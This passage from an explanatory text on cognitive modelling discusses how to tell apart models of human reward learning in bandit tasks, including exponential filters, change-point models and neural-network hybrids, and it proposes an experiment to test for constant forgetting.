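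Some models make such similar predictions that choices alone can't distinguish them. An exponential filter, for example, can closely follow the change model when changes are frequent. In a review published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS, a reviewer of a later paper on this approximation objected that the behavioural data could not distinguish the two models, and noted that the researchers agreed. The red arms in the six-armed bandit changed every four trials on average, so choices on those arms are poorly suited to telling the models apart.

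A simple model can also fit choices better than the other models in a comparison and still miss much of what people do. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026), 862 people made over 600,000 choices in a four-armed bandit with drifting rewards. Neural networks, and hybrids of networks and psychological models, captured patterns in these choices that basic reinforcement learning models missed.

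Heilbron and Meyniel's test avoids part of this problem because it relies on a specific prediction instead of overall fit. It rules out constant forgetting as a complete explanation of their results, but people may still use constant forgetting in other tasks. None of these bandit experiments includes a comparable test. One could give people several arms that always change together, make a trusted arm fail, and check whether they also rely less on an arm they haven't played since the failure.
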